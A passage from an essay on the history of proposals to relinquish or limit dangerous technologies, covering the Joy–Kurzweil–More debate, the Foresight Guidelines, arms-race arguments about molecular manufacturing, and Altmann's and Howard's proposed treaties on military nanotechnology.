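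Physics makes this much harder. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, examined the limits on such machines, including how fast they could spread, what energy and chemical elements they needed, and how much heat they gave off. He assumed they would use about 100 megajoules to process each kilogram of material. At that rate, the machines in the example would release about 100 times as much energy in their last hour as sunlight brings to the whole Earth in an hour. The heat would have destroyed them long before then. Slower machines would stay cooler, but people would have time to find and destroy them.

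Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote a list of five abilities that grey goo would have to combine in one tiny machine: moving around, protecting itself with a shell, carrying complete blueprints, digesting whatever chemicals it met, and building copies of itself. A machine made to work inside a factory would not need most of these, so they conclude that nobody could create grey goo by accident. That is too certain a claim about machines that do not exist, but the list does make an accident look unlikely. It is less reassuring about a deliberate attack, which the laws of physics do not seem to rule out, or about biology, since many ordinary bacteria already have all five abilities.

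### Giving up less

The inventor Ray Kurzweil had set off Joy's worries in 1998 by telling him that people would merge with intelligent machines. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed that the dangers were real and said that he often defended Joy's forecasts against sceptics. But he rejected relinquishment, at least as he understood it. He argued that engineers in every industry were making things smaller, for many different reasons, and would eventually reach the scale of molecules, so nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project. Stopping them would mean stopping much of modern technology, including treatments for cancer.

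Kurzweil proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, giving up only specified dangerous designs or capabilities while the rest of the field continues. For example, nanotechnologists could agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, or machines that carry their own instructions for copying. Ralph Merkle had designed an alternative called the broadcast architecture, in which machines can copy themselves only while a secure central computer is sending them instructions. Living cells cannot work this way because they carry their instructions in their DNA, so Kurzweil thought nanotechnology would be safer than biotechnology in this respect.

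Fine-grained relinquishment gives up much less than Joy's version, but it works only if somebody can specify the dangerous designs in advance. *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007) describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice instead made a strain of mousepox that killed every mouse it infected. A list of forbidden experiments drawn up beforehand would probably have left that one out. Joy could fairly cite the case as proof that harmless research can produce dangerous knowledge. But a ban broad enough to prevent it would have covered much ordinary work on viruses, so the case gives weaker support to the relinquishment he proposes.

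### The Foresight Guidelines

The most detailed attempt at fine-grained relinquishment began before Joy's essay. Drexler had founded the Foresight Institute in the 1980s to prepare society for nanotechnology. In February 1999 it and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a workshop to draft safety guidelines in Monterey, California. Drexler, Merkle and Glenn Reynolds, a law professor, took part. The group was still debating whether its draft was ready to publish when Joy's essay appeared. The group invited Joy to a session in May 2000, where he suggested that developers should have to carry insurance, and it published a revised version soon afterwards.

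The central rule is that "artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". The Guidelines also discourage developers from letting replicators evolve, and ask them to limit the spread of such machines and make them traceable. They propose several technical safeguards:

- **Artificial "vitamins".** The machine depends on a fuel or ingredient that does not exist in nature, so it starves if it escapes.
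- **Broadcast instructions.** The machine cannot copy itself, or in some cases even run, without a signal from outside.
- **Encrypted blueprints.** Any error in copying turns the whole blueprint into nonsense, so a mutant cannot work and the machines cannot evolve.
- **Expiry dates and audit trails.** The machine shuts itself down after a set time, and the system records what it has copied.

Later versions of the Guidelines argued that obeying the central rule would place very little burden on industry. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) explains that a molecular factory can work like a conventional one, with fixed machines passing parts along. A machine removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb taken from its socket. Jacobstein also turned the Guidelines into scorecards on which professionals, companies and governments could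 grade themselves from 0 to 5.

The Guidelines had little force, as their reliance on self-grading shows. The first company to endorse them, Zyvex, employed Merkle and the researcher Robert Freitas, who had helped to write them. In 2003 the Guidelines influenced a nanotechnology bill in the US Congress. According to Freitas and Merkle, the House of Representatives wanted a safety study that would cover self-replicating machines, encryption and defensive technologies. The final law provided only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

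Even binding Guidelines could not stop a hostile builder. The designer chooses whether to include each safeguard, so someone who wants a weapon can leave out the vitamin dependence and the expiry date. Jacobstein admits that a "sophisticated and determined adversary" could get around most guidelines and built-in controls, and suggests monitoring and an "immune system" as a second line of defence. Joy feared this kind of shield, and Jacobstein concedes that someone might program it to attack itself. The Guidelines therefore mainly protect against carelessness, but Reynolds thought deliberate abuse was the bigger problem.

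### Would a ban hold?

In 2003, when some campaigners were calling for a moratorium on nanotechnology, Reynolds compared prohibition, military control and light regulation. He thought prohibition would fail for four reasons. A ban on assemblers alone would allow nearly all the research that leads to them, while a wider ban would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology. Inspectors would have little to look for, because researchers used computers and microscopes they could build themselves. Officials would have to approve so much legitimate work in advance that progress would slow everywhere. Even if a ban stopped 99.999 percent of the research, the rest might give a rogue state a monopoly.

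Military control would keep the technology in secret government laboratories, as the United States had tried to do with atomic energy. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information was "born classified", or secret from the moment anyone thought of it. One small company with no government contracts tried to patent an invention and learned that it contained a secret about making nuclear material. The law then barred its staff from their own invention until they had security clearance. Reynolds expected more such absurdities with nanotechnology, because more people could do the work. Secret laboratories would also get less outside criticism, which would make their machines less safe. Officials might also end up deciding who received new cures.

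He preferred light regulation, modelled on the rules for genetic engineering that scientists began writing at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Laboratories would contain their replicators, governments would license the riskiest work and control exports, and much of the remaining oversight would come from professional norms. He admitted that determined offenders could evade all these measures.

The philosopher Max More criticized relinquishment more harshly in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He said that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large benefits and military uses. Governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and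 authoritarian ambition".

Kurzweil likewise warned that a broad ban would drive work underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on deadly expertise. The Foresight Institute argued that a 99.99 percent effective ban would leave development to the 0.01 percent who ignored it.

These arguments assume that a few outlaws could do what the whole field could. Whether that is true depends on how difficult the technology is. Governments and companies have legally spent billions of dollars on nanotechnology since 2000, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, so a hidden group without journals, suppliers or new graduates would hardly have built one. The critics have a much better case in biology. By 2003, scientists could build a virus in an ordinary laboratory with off-the-shelf equipment, and one expert told The Washington Post that the newest method could produce HIV in two weeks.

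Reynolds's historical example is weak for a similar reason. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, he blames an 1875 British ban on private experiments with explosives and rockets for the fact that German missiles later hit London and not the other way round. German rocket clubs did train some of the engineers, but building the missiles took the German army's money, and Britain won the war without such missiles.

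Still, Joy's own premises make his remedy hard to enforce. If one person with the right knowledge could cause a catastrophe, inspectors would have to watch what individuals learn and do at home. Joy proposed that scientists watch one another, which is sensible for a laboratory with 50 employees but does nothing about someone working alone. Keeping an idea secret does not delay it for long either. Drexler at first told almost nobody about nanotechnology because he feared where it might lead. Then he realised that other people could think of it too, and later discovered that the physicist Richard Feynman had described the basic principles decades earlier.

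### Building defences first

Freitas and Merkle add that a ban would slow defensive research most, because the people who would obey it are the ones who would have built the defences. Joy answered Freitas in late 2000 that a shield against grey goo looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

He may have been right about that shield, but his claim about shields in general was too sweeping. A vaccine is a shield, and it is normally far safer than the disease. His point about time is stronger. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public in 2020, within a year of the discovery of the virus. That was very fast, but more than a million people had already died.

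Kurzweil was more hopeful because people had coped well with computer viruses. He estimated that, thanks to protective software, the viruses' harm was less than a thousandth of the benefit from computers and networks. He acknowledged that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would work much harder to stop something lethal. They probably would, but a software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, while a vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured and delivered to each person.

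In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect people from the dangerous ones. In *Existential Risks* he agreed that a ban on a profitable technology would probably be violated. Some violations are tolerable, as with bans on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single violation of a ban on self-copying machines could be fatal. Governments might still be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a government would promote vaccines, sensors and protective equipment, and delay work on biological weapons for as long as possible.

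Slowing a dangerous technology requires much the same cooperation as banning it. Bostrom accepted that some states might refuse to cooperate. He thought other states should be ready to use force against them in the extreme case where an uncontrolled assembler would probably destroy the living world.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a simple model in which faster scientific growth makes defenders safer. Large organisations use the newest science for defence, and small groups that might attack are T years behind them. If science grows at a rate g a year, the defenders' advantage is proportional to (1 + g)^T. If the lag is ten years and science is equally likely to help either side, growth of 5 percent a year gives the defenders 1.63 times the attackers' capabilities, while growth of 2 percent gives them only 1.22 times. AI could shrink this lead.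 If it gave small groups half of the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the defenders' advantage at 5 percent growth would fall from 1.63 to 1.24 times.

The conclusion depends on the lag staying the same. If relinquishment kept dangerous knowledge away from small groups for 30 years, the defenders would have 1.81 times the attackers' capabilities even at 2 percent growth. Joy wanted to limit access to knowledge, which amounts to making the lag longer, so the model does not refute him. The model also counts all capabilities equally, but a lead of any size does little good if the attackers need only one weapon that nobody can stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technologies because they would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction.

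People who accept differential development can still disagree about what should come first. Bostrom wanted superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) to arrive early because he thought it could help people survive nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the same principle to argue for delay. It treats AI as probably the most dangerous new technology, so delaying it by a year for more safety research might reduce the total risk, though delaying it by centuries probably would not. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) adds that going slowly lets people learn how dangerous a technology is while they are still using little of it.

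Delaying dangerous research helps only if people use the extra time to prepare. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important new AI capabilities with the time people need to respond to each one. If capabilities arrive every six months and each response takes a year, safeguards may fall behind unless existing ones already cover the new behaviour.

### The cost of going without

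More also thought relinquishment was morally wrong because billions of people were suffering from diseases, among which he counted ageing, that the new technologies might cure. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and hell would be infinitely bad. He said Joy reached his conclusion by treating relinquishment as a small sacrifice.

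Around 2000, about 50 million people died each year out of six billion. If the new technologies would have prevented all those deaths, an assumption very generous to More, a year's delay would have led to 50 million deaths, a little under 1 percent of everyone alive. The delay would have been justified if it lowered the risk of human extinction by about one percentage point, even without counting future generations. A permanent ban would have to lower the risk far more, so the lost benefits are a much stronger argument against a ban than against a pause.

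More argued that relinquishment would not reduce the risk of extinction at all, because it had practically no chance of working globally. He added that even if it did improve the odds of survival, he would value the search for knowledge above mere survival. Few people who want to avoid extinction will agree with this second claim, and his case is stronger without it.

Hughes argues, more practically, that giving up technology is also dangerous. New diseases, climate change and asteroids threaten people whether or not they do research, and some of the technologies on Joy's list could help against them. Hughes instead wanted international agencies with the power to inspect and punish. But his own account of Iraq, Iran and North Korea shows how often governments defy inspectors, so his proposal has much the same problem as Joy's.

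### Joy and his critics move closer

Joy was not satisfied with his own remedies. By late 2003 he had written two book manuscripts, one a warning and the other a set of proposals, and had published neither. In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he complained that investors kept putting money into dangerous fields because they would not have to pay for the damage. But he also said that the technologies would not stop on their own, so the "good guys" needed as big a head start as possible. Freitas and Merkle took this as an admission that they had been right. The view Joy gave Wired is closer to Bostrom's position than to his own essay of 2000.

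Joy's critics had also changed their positions. In 2000 Freitas called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves. In 2004 Drexler and a colleague, Chris Phoenix, wrote that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. Both sides now wanted to ban these machines, which had frightened Joy most, but they disagreed about how much else to ban.

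In 2005 Joy and Kurzweil found a case on which they agreed. Scientists in the United States had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and published its genome. In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) objected to the publication. They called for agreements among scientific organisations to limit such publications and for "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses. Their proposal combined fine-grained relinquishment with differential development, but it came too late for the 1918 virus, whose genome was already public.

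Joy kept to this narrower position. In 2006 he told New Scientist that society should limit access to the most dangerous information (Huang, 2006, *How much do we need to know?*). The same year, his venture-capital firm set up a $200 million fund to invest in defences against pandemics and biological attack.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast in 2000 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
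| Joy: molecular electronics would be enormously lucrative within the decade | Wrong. The industry kept improving silicon chips |
| Joy: a breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within 20 years | Wrong. Nobody has built one |
| Kurzweil: self-replicating nanomachines were probably more than two decades away | Right so far |
| Kurzweil: an ordinary biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen deadlier than an atomic bomb | Close. Laboratories can rebuild known viruses from published genomes, but no terrorist is known to have done so |
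| Joy: computers a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000 would be likely by 2030 | Close. Leading AI chips reach roughly that speed on simple calculations, at a much higher price |
| Joy: an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030 | Close for the intelligence, less so for the robot |

Bill Joy was most wrong about nanotechnology, which produced the best-known image of the debate. Max More made the opposite mistakes, calling genetic engineering an insignificant danger compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI, and remarking that AI seemed to get further away with every step forward.

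AI has come very close to what Joy described. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. It has also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Robots are further behind. Humanoids have packed car parts in factory trials, but none can build another humanoid from raw materials.

Joy was also right that private companies would lead the work. He was wrong, at least about AI, to think that the new technologies would need no large facilities. Developing the strongest models takes data centres full of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford and which governments can find. But running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips than developing it did.

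## What limits were proposed for military nanotechnology?

Joy and his critics argued mostly about accidents and terrorists. A smaller group of writers worried more about governments, which had the money to turn nanotechnology into weapons and rivals to use them against. These writers' proposals ranged from a world security system to a minimum size for toy robots.

### Why an hour's head start could matter

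In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) asked what would happen if two roughly equal powers both had molecular manufacturing. An ordinary arms factory makes weapons at a steady rate, but self-copying machines would first make more machines, and Gubrud thought each copy might take as little as 15 minutes. The machines would multiply until they ran short of materials or energy, perhaps within hours. They would then switch to making weapons, and the whole build-up might take a day.

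Suppose two such countries each begin with one machine and have materials for about a million, but the second country starts an hour late:

| Hours after the first country starts | First country's machines | Second country's machines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 to 1 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 256 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 16 to 1 |
| 5½ | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 4 to 1 |
| 6 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | Equal |

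The second country has missed four doublings, so it stays behind by 16 to 1 until the first runs out of materials, then catches up within an hour. The leader therefore has a reason to attack before its advantage disappears. Its rival can work this out too, so the safest course for each is to start building first. Gubrud thought even a lead of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike.

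Delays matter much less in ordinary arms races. The American missile force of 1961–65 doubled about every ten months. At that rate, an hour's delay makes no difference, and a month's delay gives the leader an advantage of only about 7 percent.

Gubrud expected the danger to continue after both countries had armed. Nobody owns the high seas or outer space, so the two fleets would mix there. Their weapons would be small and extremely numerous, and as the numbers grew, opposing weapons would be closer together and an attack would take less time. An attacker could order all its weapons to fire at the same moment, while the victim's warning would have to travel from one weapon to the next. Missile submarines had made the Cold War more stable because they were hard to find, but swarms of tiny sensors would find them.

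Gubrud considered whether nuclear weapons would deter such a war. A country with molecular manufacturing might dig shelters for its whole population and build almost any number of interceptors, and its rival might respond by building millions of warheads. The result would be a far more terrifying balance than the Cold War's, and perhaps an unstable one. Gubrud doubted that any country would ever get far enough ahead to disarm all the others, but he thought the fear that one might was the most compelling reason to expect a race.

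Much of this argument, Gubrud added, applies to advanced AI even if assemblers prove impossible. People limit how fast a country can arm, because they get tired, make mistakes and take 20 years to educate. AI that could run mines, factories and armies would remove that limit, and a fully automated industry could in principle copy itself. Gubrud acknowledged that it would do so much more slowly than assemblers would, but the slower pace weakens his argument more than he allowed. If an automated factory takes six months to build another, a country with a month's head start would have about 12 percent more factories than its rival. AI might still invent a decisive weapon during that month, but the danger would then come from the invention rather than the growth in factories.

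Gubrud's immediate proposals were fairly conventional. He wanted a treaty against placing weapons in orbit or targeting satellites from the ground, an agreement on who owns the resources of the sea and space, and further nuclear disarmament. Countries could also let others monitor their territory to confirm that nobody was mass-producing weapons. The monitoring would have to be continuous, since a country could build an overwhelming arsenal between weekly inspections.

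He expected governments to abandon weak arrangements of this kind in a serious crisis. He argued that they would eventually need an integrated international security system, in effect a single regime for the whole world, though each country would keep its local laws. He did not explain how armed rivals would create such a system, but he noted that they might start too late, because only public fear of war creates pressure for arms control, and the public is least afraid in peacetime, when agreement is easiest.

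### Two drafts of an Inner Space Treaty

Sean Howard edited *Disarmament Diplomacy*, the journal of the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. In *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, Howard (2002) took up Joy's warning and proposed a treaty to protect "inner space", the world of atoms and molecules. He thought a treaty could either regulate nanotechnology or abolish it, but not both, so he drafted a treaty for each approach.

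Version A adapts the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 almost clause by clause. Member countries could engineer atoms and molecules only for peaceful purposes, and could not develop, test or deploy any nanotechnological weapon. They would license and supervise their companies, and pay for any damage to other members. They would consult the other members before a risky experiment, and tell the United Nations and the public as much as practicable about their work. Inspectors from other member countries could visit any nanotechnology facility after reasonable notice.

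Howard's inspection clause is much more demanding than the one in the Outer Space Treaty, on which it is based. The treaty opens bases on the Moon and other celestial bodies to visitors, and no such bases existed in 1967. Howard's version would open laboratories and factories all over the Earth. He recognised that there would be vastly more facilities to inspect, and asked how inspectors could do their job without exposing commercial secrets, but he had no answer.

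He also could not say who would separate defensive from offensive research. His example was a $50 million contract that the US Army had just given the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop new uniforms, which were meant to stop bullets, keep out biological weapons and stiffen into a cast around a broken limb. The project's director also looked forward to the psychological effect that soldiers who could leap over 20-foot walls would have on an enemy. Version A allows military research for peaceful purposes and forbids weapons, but it leaves unclear which category such uniforms belong to.

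Version B avoids that question by banning nanoscale engineering for any purpose. An Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology would carry out inspections, including challenge inspections of suspicious sites, and could refer offenders to the Security Council. The preamble condemns nanotechnology in the words Fermi and Rabi used about the hydrogen bomb.

Inspectors under Version B would have to decide what counts as nanotechnology, though they would not have to judge anyone's intentions. Howard quoted a dictionary definition that covers work on dimensions below 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). By then, manufacturers were already using structures of about that size in computer chips, hard disks, catalysts and cosmetics, so a strict ban would have closed large industries, most of them unconnected to weapons. Howard was willing to go further, accepting in a note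 that protecting the inside of the atom would logically also mean giving up nuclear power and nuclear research.

Howard offered the drafts to start a debate and did not expect early negotiations. The Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for such talks in Geneva, had listed new weapons of mass destruction among its possible topics since 1978, but it had never taken the subject up and was deadlocked by then. Nanotechnology was also at an early stage, which raised the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict when it is new, but by the time they are clear, the technology is hard to control.

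### Altmann's seven limits

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist at the University of Dortmund, looked for particular weapons to limit. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), a study funded by the German Foundation for Peace Research, he called the Inner Space Treaty "not very convincing". Altmann had written about military nanotechnology with Gubrud in 2002 and took self-copying machines seriously as a possibility, but he left them out of this study and concentrated on weapons that armies might have in ten or twenty years.

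Preventive arms control, as he practised it, has four steps. Researchers first study what a technology could do, and then how armed forces would use it. They judge the results against a set of criteria. Finally, they devise limits and ways to verify compliance, which governments can then negotiate.

The ten criteria fall into three groups. The first group is legal and covers whether a weapon would endanger arms control treaties, break the law of war or help to make weapons of mass destruction. The second is about stability and covers whether the weapon would make a military confrontation more dangerous, start a technological arms race or spread to others. The third covers harm in peacetime to people, the environment, political systems and infrastructure such as water supplies.

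A small armed robot fails most of these tests. It could act as a landmine without legally being one, because the mine treaty covers munitions placed on or near the ground and the robot moves. It could not tell a soldier from a civilian. In peacetime, an army could secretly send thousands of them into a rival's command posts, ready to strike. A rival that found one could hardly tell whether it was there to spy or to attack. A terrorist could send one under a bedroom door to attack the person inside.

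The criteria were less useful for choosing between weapons. Altmann found reasons to fear an arms race in practically every military use of nanotechnology and reasons to fear proliferation in all of them, so those two criteria barely separated one use from another. He also admitted that some of his other judgments were arbitrary. He did much of the selection at the last step, when he weighed each danger against civilian benefits and considered what an inspector could check. Many of his limits are on size because an inspector can see that a sensor is less than three centimetres long, but not what its software does.

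| Area | Recommended limit | Exceptions and details |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered sensors | Ban on self-contained sensors smaller than 3–5 cm | Possible exceptions for important civilian uses |
| New conventional weapons | Ban on small arms, light weapons and ammunition without metal, and on missiles smaller than 0.2–0.5 m | Fireworks and rescue lines for stranded ships allowed |
| Changes to the human body | Ten-year moratorium on implants and other alterations without a medical purpose | Civilian and military, with the option to extend it |
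| Armed autonomous systems | Ban on reusable armed vehicles without a crew | Numerical limits on unarmed ones. If a ban proves impossible, a human must decide on every attack |
| Small robots | Ban on mobile machines smaller than 0.2–0.5 m | Surgery, narrow pipes, dangerous buildings and other planets allowed |
| Small satellites | Ban on all space weapons | Notification and inspection of small satellites and launchers |
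| Chemical and biological weapons | Keep both conventions and make clear that they cover artificial agents | Add inspections to the biological convention |

Altmann set a fixed length only for the moratorium on altering the human body, to give society time to debate such changes before armies made them normal. He intended the bans to be permanent and to apply from the development stage onward.

He chose the wording to take as few weapons as possible from existing armies. The crewless weapons and vehicles already in service were more than a metre long, so a limit of 0.2 to 0.5 metres on small robots would not affect them. The word "reusable" excluded cruise missiles, which many countries owned. He wrote "without a crew" instead of "autonomous" because an army could secretly reprogram a remotely controlled vehicle to act alone. The main existing weapon affected would have been the American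 Predator drone, which could no longer have carried Hellfire missiles.

Civilians would have given up more, because the ban on small robots also covered toys and hobby aircraft. Altmann wanted to ban toy robots smaller than about 20 centimetres, and he did not expect the toy industry to object much. This limit now looks like the least realistic of his proposals, since shops sell drones that fit in a child's hand.

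Any agreement also depended on the United States. Altmann estimated that it was spending 4 to 10 times as much on military nanotechnology as all other countries combined. He thought it was probably in a race with itself, and could hold back for a considerable time while it negotiated a treaty, without falling behind. If it didn't hold back, the weapons would reach its enemies through exports and imitation. If the United States refused a treaty, other countries could sign treaties without it, as they had with landmines.

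His appeal to American self-interest works best for tiny robots and metal-free guns, which would help an assassin more than a superpower. It is much weaker for armed drones, because the United States was already using them and had few rivals that could respond with armed drones of their own.

### An international administrator

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small American organisation founded to study molecular manufacturing, wanted to control the machines that would do the manufacturing. KurzweilAI's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) reports that the center's research director, Chris Phoenix, expected the technology within 30 years, possibly within ten. He imagined "nanofactories" that could build a huge range of products, including more nanofactories.

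Phoenix also feared an unstable arms race, but for a slightly different reason from Gubrud's. *Molecular Manufacturing* argues that if countries could develop new weapons very quickly, they would have less chance to watch one another and would be less sure what a rival might soon have. This could make a race dangerous even if neither side was far ahead in numbers.

In October 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) proposed a special administrative system to manage molecular nanotechnology. "We don't need it today," its executive director, Mike Treder, said in the center's *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), but he warned that it would take time to create. According to KurzweilAI's *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003), he wanted the system to cover the whole world because the main threat was that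 someone could make dangerous weapons secretly or in large quantities. He admitted that the system would be extremely difficult to design and even harder to put in place.

Part of the difficulty was that different problems seemed to need different rules. In a summary carried by Nanotechnology Now, the organisation described three groups: guardians, who may use force and deception to prevent loss; traders, who rely on honesty; and people who handle information, who should share it as widely as possible. A nanofactory would involve all three, because its design would be information that anyone could copy, its products would be goods for sale, and some of those goods would be weapons. If an agency treated the nanofactory only as a weapon, it would keep cheap goods from poor countries, but if it shared the design freely, it would give everyone the means to make weapons.

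Treder later listed the organisation's aims, which included preventing an arms race and ensuring that no country, bloc or company had a monopoly. These aims conflict unless somebody has authority over the competitors, because rivals that each have nanofactories can race, while a sole owner has a monopoly. The international administrator would probably need to control the factories itself, much as the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have controlled uranium. That plan failed even though uranium mines are much easier to guard than a design that anyone can copy.

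The Center's proposal was less developed than Howard's drafts or Altmann's limits. It called for an institution but did not specify who would run it or what it could inspect. Treder and Phoenix were more cautious in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, writing that "some form of international regulation may be required" and that nobody knew how long the technology would take to develop.

### What appeared and what did not

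By 2013 armies had some of the small weapons Altmann had wanted to prevent. *Revolutionary Technologies and International Security* (Altmann 2013), a lecture at a course on disarmament, lists the Israeli Mini-Spike, a four-kilogram guided missile for use against people, and the American Switchblade, which weighs 2.5 kilograms with its launcher and bag and can fly ten kilometres. An American company had built a flying robot shaped like a hummingbird for the Pentagon. It had a wingspan of 16 centimetres, weighed 19 grams and could carry a video camera for 11 minutes. Other researchers with Pentagon funding had implanted electrodes in moths to control their flight.

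Self-copying nanorobots had not appeared, and Altmann still called them too speculative. Kosal (2014) found in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the wholly new class of weapons enthusiasts had predicted "remains to be realized". Meanwhile, manufacturers were putting nanoparticles into sunscreens, clothes, paints and solar cells, and producing some nanomaterials by the ton. The fastest arms race Gubrud described depends on an assembler that still does not exist, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted his argument.

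Altmann's forecast was much better, although nanotechnology contributed to the new weapons mainly through smaller and faster computer chips. The wording of his proposed bans suits these weapons less well. Russia and Ukraine have used enormous numbers of small attack drones against each other, most of which fly once and explode. His ban on armed vehicles would not have covered these, because he limited it to reusable vehicles in order to exempt cruise missiles. Many of the drones are between 20 and 50 centimetres across, so his separate ban on small robots would have covered them only if negotiators had set the size limit at the upper end of the range he proposed.

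Altmann had feared that armies would develop guns without metal and lose control of them, but hobbyists with 3-D printers made the first well-known plastic guns in 2013. A 1988 American law already required guns to contain enough metal to set off a detector, as Altmann also proposed. People who print guns can ignore that law, just as designers could ignore the Foresight Guidelines.

One of the treaties Altmann wanted to build on has also collapsed. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, and he hoped its members would add robotic weapons to the list. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO countries then suspended their participation.

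### Why there was no nanotechnology treaty

Governments never negotiated a treaty on military nanotechnology. The simplest reason is that the most feared version of the technology did not arrive. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, found no consensus that machines could build large products atom by atom, and little academic work directly on the question. Diplomats were also already struggling to deal with existing weapons. Many of the campaigners interested in nanotechnology, including the ETC Group, were concerned with what tiny particles might do to health and the environment.

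The weapons that did appear had little in common except small parts. Guided missiles, plastic pistols and brain implants come from different industries and worry different people. The campaign against blinding lasers sought to prevent one injury from one kind of weapon, whereas "nanotechnology" refers to a scale of size. A government could therefore reasonably ask why it should discuss drones and poisons together.

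Verification was a further obstacle. The Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology risk governance to include weapons* reports that representatives of non-governmental organisations at a July 2006 conference in Switzerland concluded that nanotechnology differed from nuclear arms in a worrying way. Nuclear rivals can count each other's weapons and reach a point where more are pointless, but if neither side can check what the other has, there is no obvious place to stop. The group also noted that existing treaties might not apply to the new weapons, and that companies and governments would both want to protect their secrets.

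Probably none of this would have mattered much if the United States had wanted a treaty. Altmann's proposal would have required the United States, which led in nearly every area, to give up the most at the start. The benefits of restraint were real but distant, while the Pentagon could already see the benefits of armed drones.

Only the proposed limit on armed autonomous systems drew a large campaign. Altmann pressed for it with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and it gained support among people who had no interest in nanotechnology. It was easier to explain than a minimum size for sensors. Most people can grasp the objection to a machine that decides whom to kill, and by then they had seen pictures of armed drones.

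The proposal became harder to verify as it became a popular cause, because the campaign concentrated on autonomy. Altmann judged in his 2013 lecture that inspectors could check a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles, but not a ban on autonomous attack, which depends on software. In his 2005 study, he had treated human control of each attack as a fallback. He defended it as a rule that, like most of the laws of war, nobody can verify in advance but investigators can apply after an attack.

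### Can arms control go weapon by weapon?

Some scholars think nanotechnology threatens the whole practice of limiting weapons one at a time. They argue that because it combines biology, chemistry, computing and materials science, the same discovery may improve a drug, a battery and a bomb. A treaty that stops one use may therefore hold back several industries, and governments that compete in those industries will resist it. The equipment may also be cheap. American University's *The Applications and Implications of Nanotechnology* mentions a website with instructions for building a DNA nanotechnology laboratory for under $500. A rival may feel threatened even by a capability that is not a weapon, such as a factory that could switch to making weapons overnight or a uniform that makes its wearer very hard to kill.

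Altmann's 2013 lecture gave this view more support than his earlier study had. He still thought inspectors could enforce his size limits on sensors, missiles and robots by visiting military sites. But they might have to search almost anywhere to find a new biochemical weapon made with small, cheap equipment, or a portable 3-D printer making guns. He imagined a treaty that allowed the United States, Russia and China 150,000 armed microrobots each, none more than two centimetres long. Inspectors would find it extremely difficult to count them, even if they had the right to search everywhere.

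The chemical and biological weapons conventions already cover some military nanotechnology because they ban agents according to their purpose. A poison made with nanotechnology is therefore as illegal as one made by ordinary means. But the wording has gaps. The chemical convention refers to "chemical action on life processes", and a lawyer might argue that a tiny machine that tears cells apart acts mechanically. In 2005 Altmann proposed that the members declare that such machines are covered. This would be far easier than negotiating a new treaty for every invention, and it fits the CNAS finding about early bans.

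Inspectors cannot easily check a purpose, however. Altmann set his limits in centimetres because inspectors could check them, but those limits went out of date as small drones became ordinary consumer goods. The rules most likely to survive a change in technology may therefore be the easiest to break unnoticed, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Weapon-by-weapon limits can still work for objects large enough to see and count, if governments agree on them before the objects become common.

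Altmann doubted that armed forces would accept inspections at any time and in any place, since they rely on secrecy to win wars. If they refused, he thought countries could either keep the existing international system and accept unregulated arms races, or gradually give a democratised United Nations the only legitimate right to use force, as governments have within their own borders. The dangers of unregulated arms races included politicians being shot by small homing missiles fired from a handbag. The United Nations option is close to Gubrud's remedy, and Altmann named the Baruch Plan as one of its precursors. The great powers would have to give up the armies that protect them from one another, but they had not yet agreed to give up any of the small weapons on his list.

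## What have environmental moratoria achieved?

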